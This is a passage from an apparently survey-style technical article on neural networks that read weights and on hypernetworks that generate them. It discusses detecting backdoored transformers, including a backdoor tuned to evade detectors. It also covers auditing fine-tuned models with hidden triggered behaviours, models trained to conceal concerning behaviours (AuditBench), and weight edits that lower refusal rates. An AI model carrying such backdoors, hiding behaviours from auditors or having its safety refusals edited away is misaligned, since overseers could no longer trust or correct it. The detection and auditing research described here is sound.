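Kabra and colleagues then split up the computation so that the language model runs five times for each forward pass of the target, once for each of five matrix products. Ordinary code does the rest, including the activation functions, normalization, biases and the addition of h. After a curriculum that started with random matrices and ended with real trained transformers, this system predicted the outputs of held-out targets with 99.0% accuracy.

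So the language model did recover a computation rather than just a correlation, but only a small one. It learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, which, as Kabra and colleagues acknowledge, a line of code does exactly. People wrote the program that combines the five products. A user could also learn everything the result shows about the target by running it. The result doesn't show whether the 45% limit would hold for larger models that can work in many steps. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), for example, a general-purpose model with no training for the task gets a Python tool for analysing a small text model's weights and has to infer which language the small model was trained on without running it.

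The second half of *Weight Oracles* covers backdoor detection. Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer 17 fixed questions about a transformer, such as whether it has dead neurons. They trained it on about 4,400 small transformers, many with deliberate defects such as dead neurons or an amplified attention matrix, but none with a backdoor. They then tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers, combining its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score.

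The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). On the standard attack alone it was 0.93. At the setting that caught 94% of the backdoored models, the reader also flagged 20% of the clean ones. A mixed test compared it with a hand-written formula based on the attention matrices:

| Attack | Language-model reader | Hand-written formula |
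|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Same, tuned to evade the statistical detectors | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Same, with a much weaker backdoor | 0.774 | 0.445 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.744 | 0.516 |

The formula was better on the attack it was designed for and close to useless on two of the others, while the language model remained effective on all four. But the language model doesn't seem to do this by working out what the targets compute. When Kabra and colleagues started its training from the simulator that had reached 99%, the overall AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73. They explain that the questions are mostly about weight statistics, for which matrix multiplication is little help, and say the language model detects statistical correlates of backdoors. It is also unclear whether a language model is needed, since they didn't compare it with a smaller detector trained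 on the same defects. The current method would be hard to scale because the number of input tokens grows with the size of the target.

### Describing what an update changed

Some recent networks write free-form descriptions of weight updates, the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, in which the fine-tuned model describes itself. Goel and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each paired with the correct description. A new copy with the adapter attached answers a question about its own fine-tuning.

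In the first test, each copy had a hidden topic that came up only after a trigger. One copy, for example, mentioned basketball only when the message began with a particular code. The adapter was trained on 4,660 copies and then tested on naming the topics of 100 others. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the copy was asked directly without it. In the second test, each copy had been trained on 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter's task was to produce the headline. It scored 4.22 on 100 copies that were not used to train it.

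An adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on headlines, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. A separate adapter, trained to name the three-digit trigger code, got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behaviour by partly activating it, whereas finding the trigger requires working backwards through whatever detects the trigger.

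These descriptions predict behaviour. Someone who reads "basketball" knows what the model will bring up, but not when. It is less clear whether the adapter reads weights. The update is added to the model's own weights, not given as input, so the adapter may be responding to the resulting activations, which would make this closer to probing. Goel and colleagues leave the question open.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled the approach up to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and trained on a much wider range of behaviours. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden, concerning behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

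The adapter also often reports behaviours that the model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training set. In a smaller model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer kept about 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the training mostly brings out information the model could already access.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) set a harder test. They trained a full copy of Qwen3-14B to describe updates that are temporarily added to its own weights. The prompt doesn't indicate the update's subject or whether it taught a fact or a behaviour. They trained the reader on 8,592 updates of each kind, plus empty and random updates for which the correct answer is that nothing was learned.

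Chen and colleagues tested the reader on 100 unseen updates of each kind. They sampled 100 answers per update and counted a success if at least one contained the complete fact or behaviour. The reader succeeded on 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Some answers got the main content but misstated a detail, or described the behaviour too broadly. These figures are far below those of Goel and colleagues, partly because stating an unknown fact in full is much harder than choosing a topic when asked for one.

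The reader responds to the specific update, but too weakly to produce the correct description reliably. Chen and colleagues compared the probability the reader assigned to that description with the right update attached and with another update of the same kind. The right update made each token of the description about 13% more probable on average.

Chen and colleagues also used the signal to edit the original model. They wrote a description of a desired behaviour, computed how the reader's weights would have to change to make that description more probable, and applied part of this change to the original model. With a description of careful tool use, changing 0.1% of the rows in the attention and MLP matrices raised the score on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, from 41.7% to 44.6%. Putting the description in the prompt gave 42.8%. On MATH-500, the score rose from 82.8% to 83.0%, a gain of one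 problem.

A separate experiment set 0.5% of the rows to zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1% when the description was about maintaining safety, and fell to 55.4% when it was about relaxing it. Gradients from the original model, which wasn't trained as a reader, didn't separate the two. The trained reader therefore helps locate weights that matter for a behaviour, even though it usually can't describe an update correctly. It provides a gradient for each row but doesn't explain what the row does or why changing it should help.

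## Hypernetworks: networks that output another network's weights

A hypernetwork outputs another network's weights, whereas the readers in the previous section take weights as input and output an answer or, at most, a gradient. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 fast weight programmers, in which a slow network learned to produce context-dependent weight changes for a fast one, as Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2026) recount in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*. Ha, Dai and Le applied it to modern architectures in 2016 and coined the word "hypernetwork".

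### Training through the target

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a target network with weights θ on an input x. In ordinary training the optimizer adjusts θ. With a hypernetwork H, the target's weights depend on a second input z, which can be a label, a task description or a whole document:

θ = H(z; φ), so the prediction is f(x; H(z; φ))

In the basic setup, training adjusts only the hypernetwork's own weights, φ, to minimize the average loss between f(x; H(z; φ)) and the right answer y over many combinations of z, x and y. Backpropagation computes the gradients for the target network's weights as usual, then continues back through the hypernetwork to compute the gradients for φ.

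A very small hypernetwork for the XOR network shows the extra step. Eight of the nine weights stay fixed, and the hypernetwork outputs only the second hidden unit's outgoing weight, w = a + b·z, where z is 0 if the target should compute "or" and 1 if it should compute XOR. At the start, a = −1 and b = 0, so the target computes "or" for both values of z. For z = 1 and the input (1, 1), the target outputs 1 instead of 0, and the slope for w is 2, as in the earlier example. Because w is computed from a and b, training changes a and b instead of changing w directly. w rises by 1 for every unit of a and by z, which is 1 here, for every unit of b, so the slopes for a and b are both 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives a = −1.2 and b = −0.2.

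The weight for XOR is now −1.4, which is closer to −2. The weight for OR has also moved, from the correct −1 to −1.2, because both tasks use a. Further training on both tasks corrects this, since only a = −1 and b = −1 fits them both.

This sharing is useful when there are too many targets to train one by one. For example, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues work on classifiers that must cope with missing measurements. With 20 possible measurements, about a million subsets could be available, and one hypernetwork can output a classifier for any of them, including subsets not seen in training. But a network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so similar values of z get similar weights. If two similar conditions need very different weights, the hypernetwork has to output a compromise.

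### The size of the output

The obvious design ends in a layer with one output for each generated weight. Suppose the layer before it has 1,024 units and the target matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. To generate that one matrix, the last layer needs 1,024 × 16,777,216 weights, or about 17 billion. That is about twice as many as in Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-weight language model that several of the systems below adapt.

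Generating a rank-8 LoRA adapter instead cuts the outputs to 65,536 and the last layer to about 67 million weights. This is the most important remedy, but it isn't enough for a whole model. Rank-8 adapters for all the attention and MLP matrices in Qwen3-8B contain about 21.8 million numbers, so a last layer that produced them all at once would have more than 20 billion weights.

**Chunks and layer embeddings.** A small generator can run many times and output one chunk of the weights per run. With chunks of 16,384 weights, it would fill the full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in 1,024 runs, and its last layer would have about 17 million weights. It needs an extra input to distinguish the runs, usually a learned vector (an embedding) for each layer or chunk. For example, *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) maps a list of a dialect's features to LoRA adapters, and adds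 a position code for the transformer block and for the query or value matrix. Each run produces its chunk without access to the others, which is a drawback because the chunks have to work together.

**Rows and columns.** The hypernetwork can compute eight vectors, rather than one for the whole adapter, and turn each into one row of A and one column of B. In the example above, the last layer then has 1,024 × 8,192 weights, about 8.4 million.

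**A bank of stored adapters.** The hypernetwork can also output only the proportions in which to mix existing adapters. In *Don't Retrain, Remix*, Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026) trained one LoRA adapter for each of several familiar websites. For a new website, a scouting agent explores the pages and writes a short manual, and a small network turns the manual into one coefficient per stored adapter. The coefficients are positive and add up to 1, so the result is always a weighted average of the stored adapters. A handful of websites is far too little data to learn to generate millions of adapter weights, but it can be enough to learn a few coefficients. On an unseen news site, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model completed 56.1% of its tasks with a mixed adapter, 10.6 points more than with an adapter transferred from other sites. The method can't supply a skill that none of the stored adapters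 has.

### Text-to-LoRA

Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn, Cetin and two co-authors published in 2025, takes a plain-language description of a task and outputs a LoRA adapter for a frozen language model. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had done something similar with an older kind of adapter. *PRISP* (2026) writes Text-to-LoRA's mapping as {(Aˡ, Bˡ)} = H(t), where t is the description and l indexes the adapted layers. The generator is a small shared network that takes a representation of the task, an embedding for the layer and an embedding for the type of matrix.

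One way to train such a generator is to fine-tune an ordinary adapter for each task, then train the hypernetwork to reproduce that adapter from the task's description. This requires the hypernetwork to match numbers that are partly arbitrary, because of the symmetry of LoRA adapters described earlier. The other way is to attach the generated adapter to the language model, compute the loss on the task's correct answers and backpropagate into the hypernetwork. The released version of Text-to-LoRA that later work uses as a baseline was trained the second way, and it outputs rank-8 adapters for two of the attention matrices in each layer.

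*LatentSkill* (2026) compared Text-to-LoRA with the alternatives on Qwen3-8B, using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The input was a skill, a written procedure for one type of chore. On the unseen part of the benchmark, the model completed 47.0% of the chores with no skill, 47.8% with Text-to-LoRA, 50.0% with an adapter fine-tuned separately for each skill, and 56.0% with the skill in the prompt.

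So the generated adapter added almost nothing here, but the test was harsh. The training set for all the generated and fine-tuned adapters covered just eight skills, five of them for ALFWorld, and a hypernetwork can't learn much about how descriptions map to weights from so few examples.

### Doc-to-LoRA

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with a document. The main target model was Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with 2 billion weights, which had to answer questions about the document from the adapter alone.

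The frozen target model processes the document, and the hypernetwork takes the resulting hidden states from every layer. For each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to the document's tokens. Each of the eight results becomes a row of A and a column of B, which gives a rank-8 adapter for one MLP matrix in that layer. The hypernetwork has 309 million weights. It splits a long document into chunks, generates an adapter for each and stacks them, so five chunks give an adapter of rank 40.

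Training uses context distillation. The same language model plays two roles: the teacher gets the document and a question, and the student gets only the question, with the generated adapter attached. The hypernetwork learns to minimize

KL( p(answer | question, document; θ) ‖ p(answer | question; θ + H(document)) )

where θ is the frozen model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Since the teacher is just the target model with the document in its prompt, a perfect hypernetwork would equal prompting and not exceed it.

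In one experiment, Charakorn and colleagues hid a sentence containing a four-digit number in filler text and asked for the number. They trained the hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens. With the adapter, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, while the target model with the text in its prompt failed beyond its limit of 8,000. For a text of 128,000 tokens, prompting needed more than 12 GB of extra memory and the adapter less than 50 MB. But a four-digit number is only about 13 bits, so the experiment tests whether the hypernetwork can find one known kind of item, and gives little evidence of how much of a document an adapter can hold.

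Ordinary reading comprehension is a better test of that. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with generated adapters reached 82.5% of its score with the passage in the prompt, about the same as when the passage was compressed to 40% of its length and kept in the prompt. Generating an adapter takes less than a second, and the adapters did better than context distillation run separately for each passage on a limited budget.

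### SHINE

*SHINE* has the same purpose, but it adapts more of the target and trains on far more text. Its target is Qwen3-8B, and it works as follows:

1. The target model processes the text (up to 1,150 tokens) followed by 148 learned placeholder tokens. During this pass it uses an extra rank-128 adapter, trained so that the placeholders collect the information in the text.
2. At each layer, the hidden states of the 148 placeholders are saved. Each has 4,096 numbers, which makes 606,208 per layer, exactly the size of the rank-8 adapters for all the attention and MLP matrices in that layer.
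3. A small transformer with four layers refines these states. It alternates between exchanging information across the target's layers and across the placeholders.
4. The refined numbers are cut up and reshaped into A and B. There is no wide last layer at all.

*SHINE* differs most from Doc-to-LoRA in the third step. In Doc-to-LoRA, each layer's adapter depends only on hidden states from the layers below it. In real training, the update to an early layer also depends on later layers, because backpropagation runs from the output backwards. SHINE's small transformer lets information flow from later layers to earlier ones as well.

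Training had two stages. In the first, on 6 billion tokens of general text, the target had to reproduce a text from the adapter alone, or complete one whose last 10% to 30% the hypernetwork had not received. In the second, it had to answer questions about a text. The main test asked 15 questions in a row about each text, and F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers:

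| How the model gets the text | F1 | Preparation per text |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 23.2 | none |
| Fine-tuned rank-8 adapter | 33.0 | 29.3 seconds |
| Adapter generated by SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 seconds |
| In the prompt | 69.4 | none |

The comparison with fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the fine-tuned adapter had only five conversations about each text to learn from. The comparison with prompting is more informative, and the gap grows with the length of the text. On SQuAD, the generated adapter scored 63.6 and prompting scored 86.8. When unrelated passages brought the text to 2,000 tokens, the adapter's score fell to 37.5, while prompting still scored 84.9.

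The adapter beat the prompt on three other sets of questions, in one case by 60.2 to 48.7. The gain probably comes more from training on the answers in such datasets, which the frozen model didn't get, than from better use of the text.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* also generates the whole adapter jointly, as a grid of small blocks that exchange information within and across layers, but uses context distillation for training. Its hypernetwork outperformed earlier ones at answering questions about documents, but still did worse than putting the document in the prompt.

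In the household-chores test, SHINE completed 61.2% of the unseen chores, compared with 56.0% when the skill was put in the prompt. LatentSkill, which uses SHINE's architecture but first trains it on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, reached 69.4%. *Parametric Skills* (2026) also continues from SHINE's pretraining with written skills. For the household chores, the hypernetworks had learned from successful runs of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, so an adapter could add information that the skill text didn't contain. But fine-tuning the whole model on the same runs gave 51.5% with the skill in the prompt, so training on o3's runs can't fully explain the hypernetworks' higher scores.

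### Program-as-Weights

A generated adapter can also give a small model a capability it lacks. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written specification of a small text-processing task, such as repairing malformed data or deciding whether an email is urgent. A 4-billion-weight language model, the compiler, turns the specification into an adapter for a frozen 0.6-billion-weight model, the interpreter, which then handles every input on the user's own computer. Compiling takes 2.33 seconds, and each compressed adapter is a 23 MB file.

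The compiler uses the bank idea on a larger scale. For each of seven types of matrix, it has 64 learned versions of A and 64 of B, shared across all layers. It averages its hidden states into one vector, which determines how to mix these matrices. A rank-64 adapter for the interpreter has about 38.5 million weights, but the compiler outputs only about 25,000 mixing coefficients. Unlike the stored website adapters, the matrices are trained together with the compiler. A second 4-billion-weight model, which Zhang and colleagues did not train further, rewrites the specification as a cleaner description with a few examples, which goes into the interpreter's prompt.

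Training used 10 million examples that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had generated, each with a specification, an input and the right output. The loss passes back through the frozen interpreter into the compiler. Zhang and colleagues then tested the system on specifications that were not in the training set:

| Model | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| 0.6B interpreter, prompted | 9.84% |
| 0.6B, one fixed rank-64 adapter for all tasks | 52.10% |
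| 0.6B, full fine-tuning for all tasks | 58.40% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 68.70% |
| 0.6B with compiled adapters | 73.78% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 85.45% |

The comparison with full fine-tuning matters most for hypernetworks, because both methods used the same data, small model and training budget. Using a separate adapter for each task scored 15.4 points higher than using one set of weights for all tasks. The lead over Qwen3-32B is less secure, because GPT-5.2 wrote both the training and test specifications. On 1,618 specifications from real users, the compiled adapters scored 50.68% and Qwen3-32B scored 51.85%. The adapters also trailed Qwen3-32B on four older text-classification benchmarks. Still, coming close to a model with about 50 times as many weights is a strong result for adapters generated in one forward pass.

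Zhang and colleagues also tried more expressive compilers, for example with separate matrices for each layer. All of them did worse than the simple version, and the paper offers no explanation.

### Learned editors

The hypernetworks described so far take text as input. A learned editor takes a gradient and outputs a weight update, usually to change one fact without disturbing others. A single step of ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact works poorly for this because the gradient also alters weights that other facts depend on.

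The output-size problem returns here, since the gradient has as many entries as the weights. MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, avoids it by using the fact that, for a single input, the gradient of a weight matrix in backpropagation is the product of two vectors. The vector u is the input to the layer, and v holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. In the XOR network with the −2 set to −1, the input (1, 1) gives u = (1, 1) and v = (2, −2), so the gradient for the four weights of the hidden layer has the rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The two vectors contain as many numbers as this 2 by 2 matrix, but for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, their 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries. The editor maps u and v to two new vectors of the same sizes, whose product is the update.

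MEND was designed for one edit at a time and breaks down when edits accumulate. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied 8,000 edits in a row to Llama-3-8B, one fact each, and measured its accuracy on the new facts. Accuracy was 0% with MEND and 9.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. RLEdit, a 2025 method, reached 81.4% by training the editor on whole sequences of edits, with a reward that also depends on keeping recent earlier edits and unrelated answers intact. HiEdit adds a second hypernetwork that chooses which half of the candidate layers to change for each fact, and it reached 82.1%. On Gemma-2-9B, HiEdit's gain over RLEdit was larger, from 69.1% to 82.1%.

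Choosing the layers mattered more for unrelated facts, on which accuracy was 48.4% with HiEdit and 30.3% when Wang and colleagues gave a trained RLEdit editor random layers. They also report that the chosen layers differ by subject. These tended to be layers 20 and 24 for facts about singers' voices, and 14 and 15 for facts about causes of death. This is suggestive, but it rests on 32 facts and doesn't explain what those layers do. The editor also relies on the gradient to locate the relevant weights.

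A hypernetwork can also edit a model based on written feedback. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model attempts a task as an agent. If it fails, a supervisor model writes a diagnosis, and a hypernetwork turns the accumulated feedback into a new adapter for the next attempt. The hypernetwork was trained on runs that had succeeded with similar feedback in the prompt, and learned to produce adapters that reproduced the same actions without that text. With a Qwen3-4B agent, the success rate on ALFWorld was 8.7% higher than with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and 13.9% higher than with Reflexion, which leaves the feedback in the prompt. People can read the diagnosis, but they can't see how the hypernetwork translates it into weights.

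### Adapters that all look alike

Generated adapters differ from fine-tuned ones in a way that question-answering scores don't reveal. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for 500 SQuAD passages and fine-tuned others on the same passages. They compared adapters for different passages by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

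| Target model | How the adapter was made | Average similarity | Average size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 0.144 | 30.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuning | 0.005 to 0.014 | 3.5 to 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 0.888 | 209.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 0.001 to 0.025 | 6.1 to 8.5 |

Most of each SHINE adapter is therefore the same for every passage. This may be because the common part gives the model a general way of answering, such as relying on the adapter for facts and keeping answers short, while a smaller part stores the passage. The passage-specific part is still large in absolute terms. If the common part accounts for 0.888 of the squared size, the remainder has a size of about 70, roughly ten times that of a fine-tuned adapter, so SHINE may be making much larger changes than it needs to.

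The similarity causes problems when a model needs several documents at once. The sum of five perpendicular adapters is about 2.2 times the size of one, but the sum of five nearly identical adapters is almost five times the size, which can push the target network far outside the range in which it works. Adding SHINE adapters for five passages gave an F1 score of 0, compared with 56.8 when each question had the adapter for its own passage.

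Yang and colleagues got better results by merging the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents before converting them into weights. With this method, SHINE scored 50.2 with two passages, 39.8 with five and 30.2 with ten. Doc-to-LoRA's score fell from 66.8 with separate adapters to 21.0 with ten merged passages. In SHINE's own SQuAD test, Qwen3-8B scored 22.0 without any passage, so merging ten passages preserves little of their information.

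### Conflicts with what the model already knows

A generated adapter does not change the base model's weights, so the old fact remains alongside its replacement. Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that such adapters can fail to replace a fact when their effect is weaker than the model's confidence in the old answer, and that selectively strengthening the adapter helps.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, used SHINE to extend this to conflicts among three sources. They collected 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answers correctly. For each question, they wrote two different false answers, put one in the prompt and gave the other to the hypernetwork. The model gave the prompt's answer 57.1% of the time, the adapter's 27.2% and its original one 8.75%. It kept its original answer mainly where it had been most confident in it, with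 an average probability of 0.962.

Zheng and colleagues then swapped the two false answers between the prompt and the adapter. In 70.7% of the cases where the model had followed the prompt, it did so again. So the model's answer depends more on whether a fact comes from the prompt or the adapter than on the fact's content, and the adapter has less influence.

The last experiment tested whether the model can combine facts from different places. Zheng and colleagues built 4,800 questions that each require a chain of two or three facts, and spread the facts over the base model, the prompt and the adapter. They made up the new facts so that none contradicted facts already in the base model. The model still couldn't combine them reliably, and it failed mainly when a chain had to connect a fact in the adapter with one in the base model or the prompt.

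## Graph hypernetworks: predicting weights for architectures never seen in training

The hypernetworks in the previous section generate weights for one fixed target architecture, from a text, a task description or a gradient. A graph hypernetwork instead takes a description of an architecture as input and outputs values for all of its weights in one forward pass, even if nobody has ever trained a network of that design. Its task is fixed, so a graph hypernetwork trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, outputs only ImageNet classifiers.

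### An architecture as a graph

The graph metanetworks described earlier need a node for every unit and an edge for every weight, because they read the weights. A graph hypernetwork has no weights to read, so its graph is far smaller. Each node is an operation, and edges run from each operation to those that use its output. ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 24 million weights, becomes a graph of 161 nodes.

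Take a small image classifier as an example. Its main operation is the convolution, which slides small grids of weights over an image. Convolution A turns the image's 3 colour channels into 64 channels using 3 by 3 grids, so it has 64 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 weights. Convolution B turns the 64 channels into 128 and has 73,728 weights. An averaging step without weights follows, and then a classification layer with 128 inputs and 10 outputs. The graph is a chain of five nodes: input, A, B, averaging, classification. (Biases and normalization steps, left out here, would be nodes of their own.)

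### From the graph to the weights

Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, introduced GHN-2, which processes such a graph in three modules:

1. **Node embedding.** Each node starts as a code for its type of operation and the shape of its weights. A learned layer turns the code into a vector of 32 numbers. B's vector now represents only "3 by 3 convolution, 64 channels in, 128 out".
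2. **Message passing.** A graph neural network updates each node's vector from its neighbours' messages, as in the graph metanetworks, but it visits the nodes in the order of the target's forward pass, then in reverse. On the way forward, B's vector picks up information about the input and A, and on the way back about the averaging step and the classification layer. Extra edges link distant nodes, with less influence the further apart they are.
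3. **Decoding.** A decoder shared by all nodes turns each vector into a block of 64 × 64 × 16 × 16 numbers, and GHN-2 then fits the block to the layer. A needs only 64 × 3 × 3 × 3 numbers, so it gets a slice. B needs 128 output channels and the block has 64, so B gets the same slice twice.

The decoder is one way to handle the output-size problem, but it makes half of B's channels exact copies of the other half. Identical units can stay identical in later training, so users of the next version, GHN-3, add a tiny amount of random noise to the predicted weights before training further.

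### Training on architectures instead of trained networks

Let a be an architecture's graph, fₐ the network with that architecture, and H the hypernetwork with weights φ. Training minimizes

(1/NM) Σⱼ Σₐ L( fₐ(xⱼ; H(a; φ)), yⱼ )

over φ, where L is the loss, j runs over N images with correct labels yⱼ, and a runs over M architectures. In each step on CIFAR-10, GHN-2 generates weights for eight architectures, runs the same 64 images through all eight networks, and backpropagates the average loss into φ. With one architecture per step, accuracy on unseen architectures fell from 66.9% to 54.3%.

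This procedure uses no trained checkpoints. Knyazev and colleagues decided against collecting architectures with their trained weights and teaching the hypernetwork to reproduce them, because training a single network can take several GPU-days and they might have needed thousands of networks. Training without checkpoints also avoids the ordering problem, since the hypernetwork has no reference weights to match and can settle on its own order of units. *NNiT* (2026) exploits this by using a graph hypernetwork to produce consistently ordered networks and training a different kind of generator on them.

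The training architectures came from DeepNets-1M, a dataset of one million randomly assembled image classifiers with up to about 3 million weights each. At the reported settings, the full CIFAR-10 training run draws about 1.7 million architectures, so it uses each one fewer than twice on average. The hypernetwork therefore can't refine the weights of any particular network and must learn things that help many networks at once. Training on only a thousand architectures worked almost as well, giving 65.1% accuracy on unseen architectures of the same kind, though accuracy dropped more on unfamiliar kinds.

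### The original purpose: ranking architectures

Graph hypernetworks began as a tool for neural architecture search, the automated design of networks. Training every candidate takes a lot of compute, but a search only has to rank them. Zhang, Ren and Urtasun (2018), in *Graph HyperNetworks for Neural Architecture Search*, used one to generate weights for 1,000 random architectures, ranked the architectures by accuracy on held-out images, and trained the best ones normally. On CIFAR-10, the top ten then averaged 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ten random architectures. The search took 0.42 GPU-days. A second search took 0.84 GPU-days and found a network that reached 97.16%, while an earlier method had taken 1,800 GPU-days to find one that reached 97.35%.

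The generated weights could perform poorly as long as better architectures still scored higher than worse ones. GHN-2 had the harder goal of generating weights that work well by themselves.

### Predicted weights used as they are

On CIFAR-10, Knyazev and colleagues compared the weights GHN-2 predicted with weights trained from a random start by stochastic gradient descent. Random guessing gets 10% accuracy.

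| Unseen architectures | Predicted weights | SGD, 1 epoch | SGD, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training set | 66.9% | 46.1% | 88.5% |
| Wider | 64.0% | 47.2% | 88.9% |
| Deeper | 60.5% | 34.2% | 84.5% |
| Without batch normalization | 36.8% | 18.0% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.6% | 61.8% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer | 11.4% | 34.5% | 75.7% |

An accuracy of 66.9% is high for a prediction that takes under a second, and SGD would need about 2,500 steps to match it, but it is more than 20 points below that of a trained network. The results on wider and deeper networks show that the method extends to sizes outside its training set. The vision transformer, a type that is rare in DeepNets-1M, did barely better than chance with its predicted weights. Networks without batch normalization did much worse. Batch normalization rescales each layer's outputs while the network runs, which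 probably hides some errors in the predicted weights.

On ImageNet the gap was wider. Networks with weights predicted by GHN-2 averaged 27.2% top-5 accuracy (how often the right category is among the network's five best guesses), about what 5,000 steps of SGD achieve. ResNet-50 reached 5.3% with predicted weights, compared with 92.9% after full training.

GHN-3, which Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien (2023), in *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?*, presented, replaces the graph neural network with a transformer that updates all nodes in parallel. This made it practical to enlarge the hypernetwork from 2.3 million to 654 million weights. They tested it on ImageNet with new DeepNets-1M architectures and with the 74 architectures for which PyTorch, a standard software library, supplies trained weights. For each method they then took the ten networks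 that did best with it, which flatters every row here:

| Method | Ten best from DeepNets-1M | Ten best from PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| GHN-2, no training | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| GHN-3, no training | 47.1% | 11.5% |
| Random weights, 1 epoch of SGD | 34.7% | 25.9% |

Scale helped a great deal, and GHN-3's predicted weights beat a full epoch of training on architectures like those in its training set. They do much worse on the architectures people actually use. Across all 74 PyTorch networks, they beat one epoch of SGD in only 5% of cases, and the ten best PyTorch networks reach 84.2% accuracy with their published weights. The predicted weights are not good enough to deploy without further training.

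### Predicted weights as a starting point

The second use, starting training from predicted weights instead of random ones, is more promising. On ImageNet, GHN-2's weights were usually a worse starting point than random ones. After one epoch of SGD, the ten best PyTorch networks reached 16.0% accuracy from GHN-2's weights, 25.9% from random weights and 40.3% from GHN-3's. GHN-3's weights gave a better result than random ones after one epoch for 55 of the 74 networks, with an average gain of 12.3 points. For the others, the result was worse by an average of 4.2 points. Most of these were networks such as EfficientNet and MobileNet that contain squeeze-and-excitation, an operation that rescales channels.

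Knyazev and colleagues also trained three networks for longer:

| Network | Starting weights | 1 epoch | 45 epochs | 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 20.6% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50 | GHN-3 | 35.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Random | 19.7% | 70.5% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-152 | GHN-3 | 34.3% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Swin-T | Random | 18.4% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Swin-T | GHN-3 | 27.1% | 73.7% | 76.4% |

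GHN-3's head start is large early in training and almost gone by the end, except for a small gain on Swin-T, a vision transformer. Part of the lead on the ResNets at 45 epochs may come from the learning rate, because the GHN-3 runs could use a lower rate than the standard one in the randomly initialized runs.

A head start that disappears during training mainly helps people who lack the compute to finish it. Training the hypernetwork also takes a lot of compute. The largest GHN-3 took 4.8 days on eight A100 GPUs, while full training of ResNet-50 takes about 0.4 days on four, so training the hypernetwork used about as much compute as 24 complete ResNet-50 runs. Its developers released it publicly so that this compute could be spread across many users.

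Predicted weights can also help on a new task with little data. When trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-50 reached 61.6% accuracy starting from random weights, 72.9% from weights predicted by GHN-3, and 74.0% from weights trained on ImageNet for one epoch. Starting from weights fully trained on ImageNet gave 88.7%. For Swin-T on CIFAR-100, GHN-3's predicted weights were no better a starting point than random ones.

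### LoGAH and larger transformers

Copying blocks works less well as networks get wider. GHN-3's largest version outputs blocks 384 channels wide, and its decoder grows with the cube of that width. *LoGAH* (Zhou, Knyazev and colleagues, 2024) estimates that predicting a language model like GPT-2 Large without copying would take a hypernetwork of at least 100 billion weights. LoGAH instead builds each weight matrix as a product of two thin ones, as in LoRA. At rank 32, a matrix of 1,280 by 1,280, the width of GPT-2 Large, takes 81,920 numbers instead of about 1.6 million. The smallest LoGAH has 2.5 million weights and can predict all 774 million weights of GPT-2 Large, although no architecture in its training set had more than 30 million.

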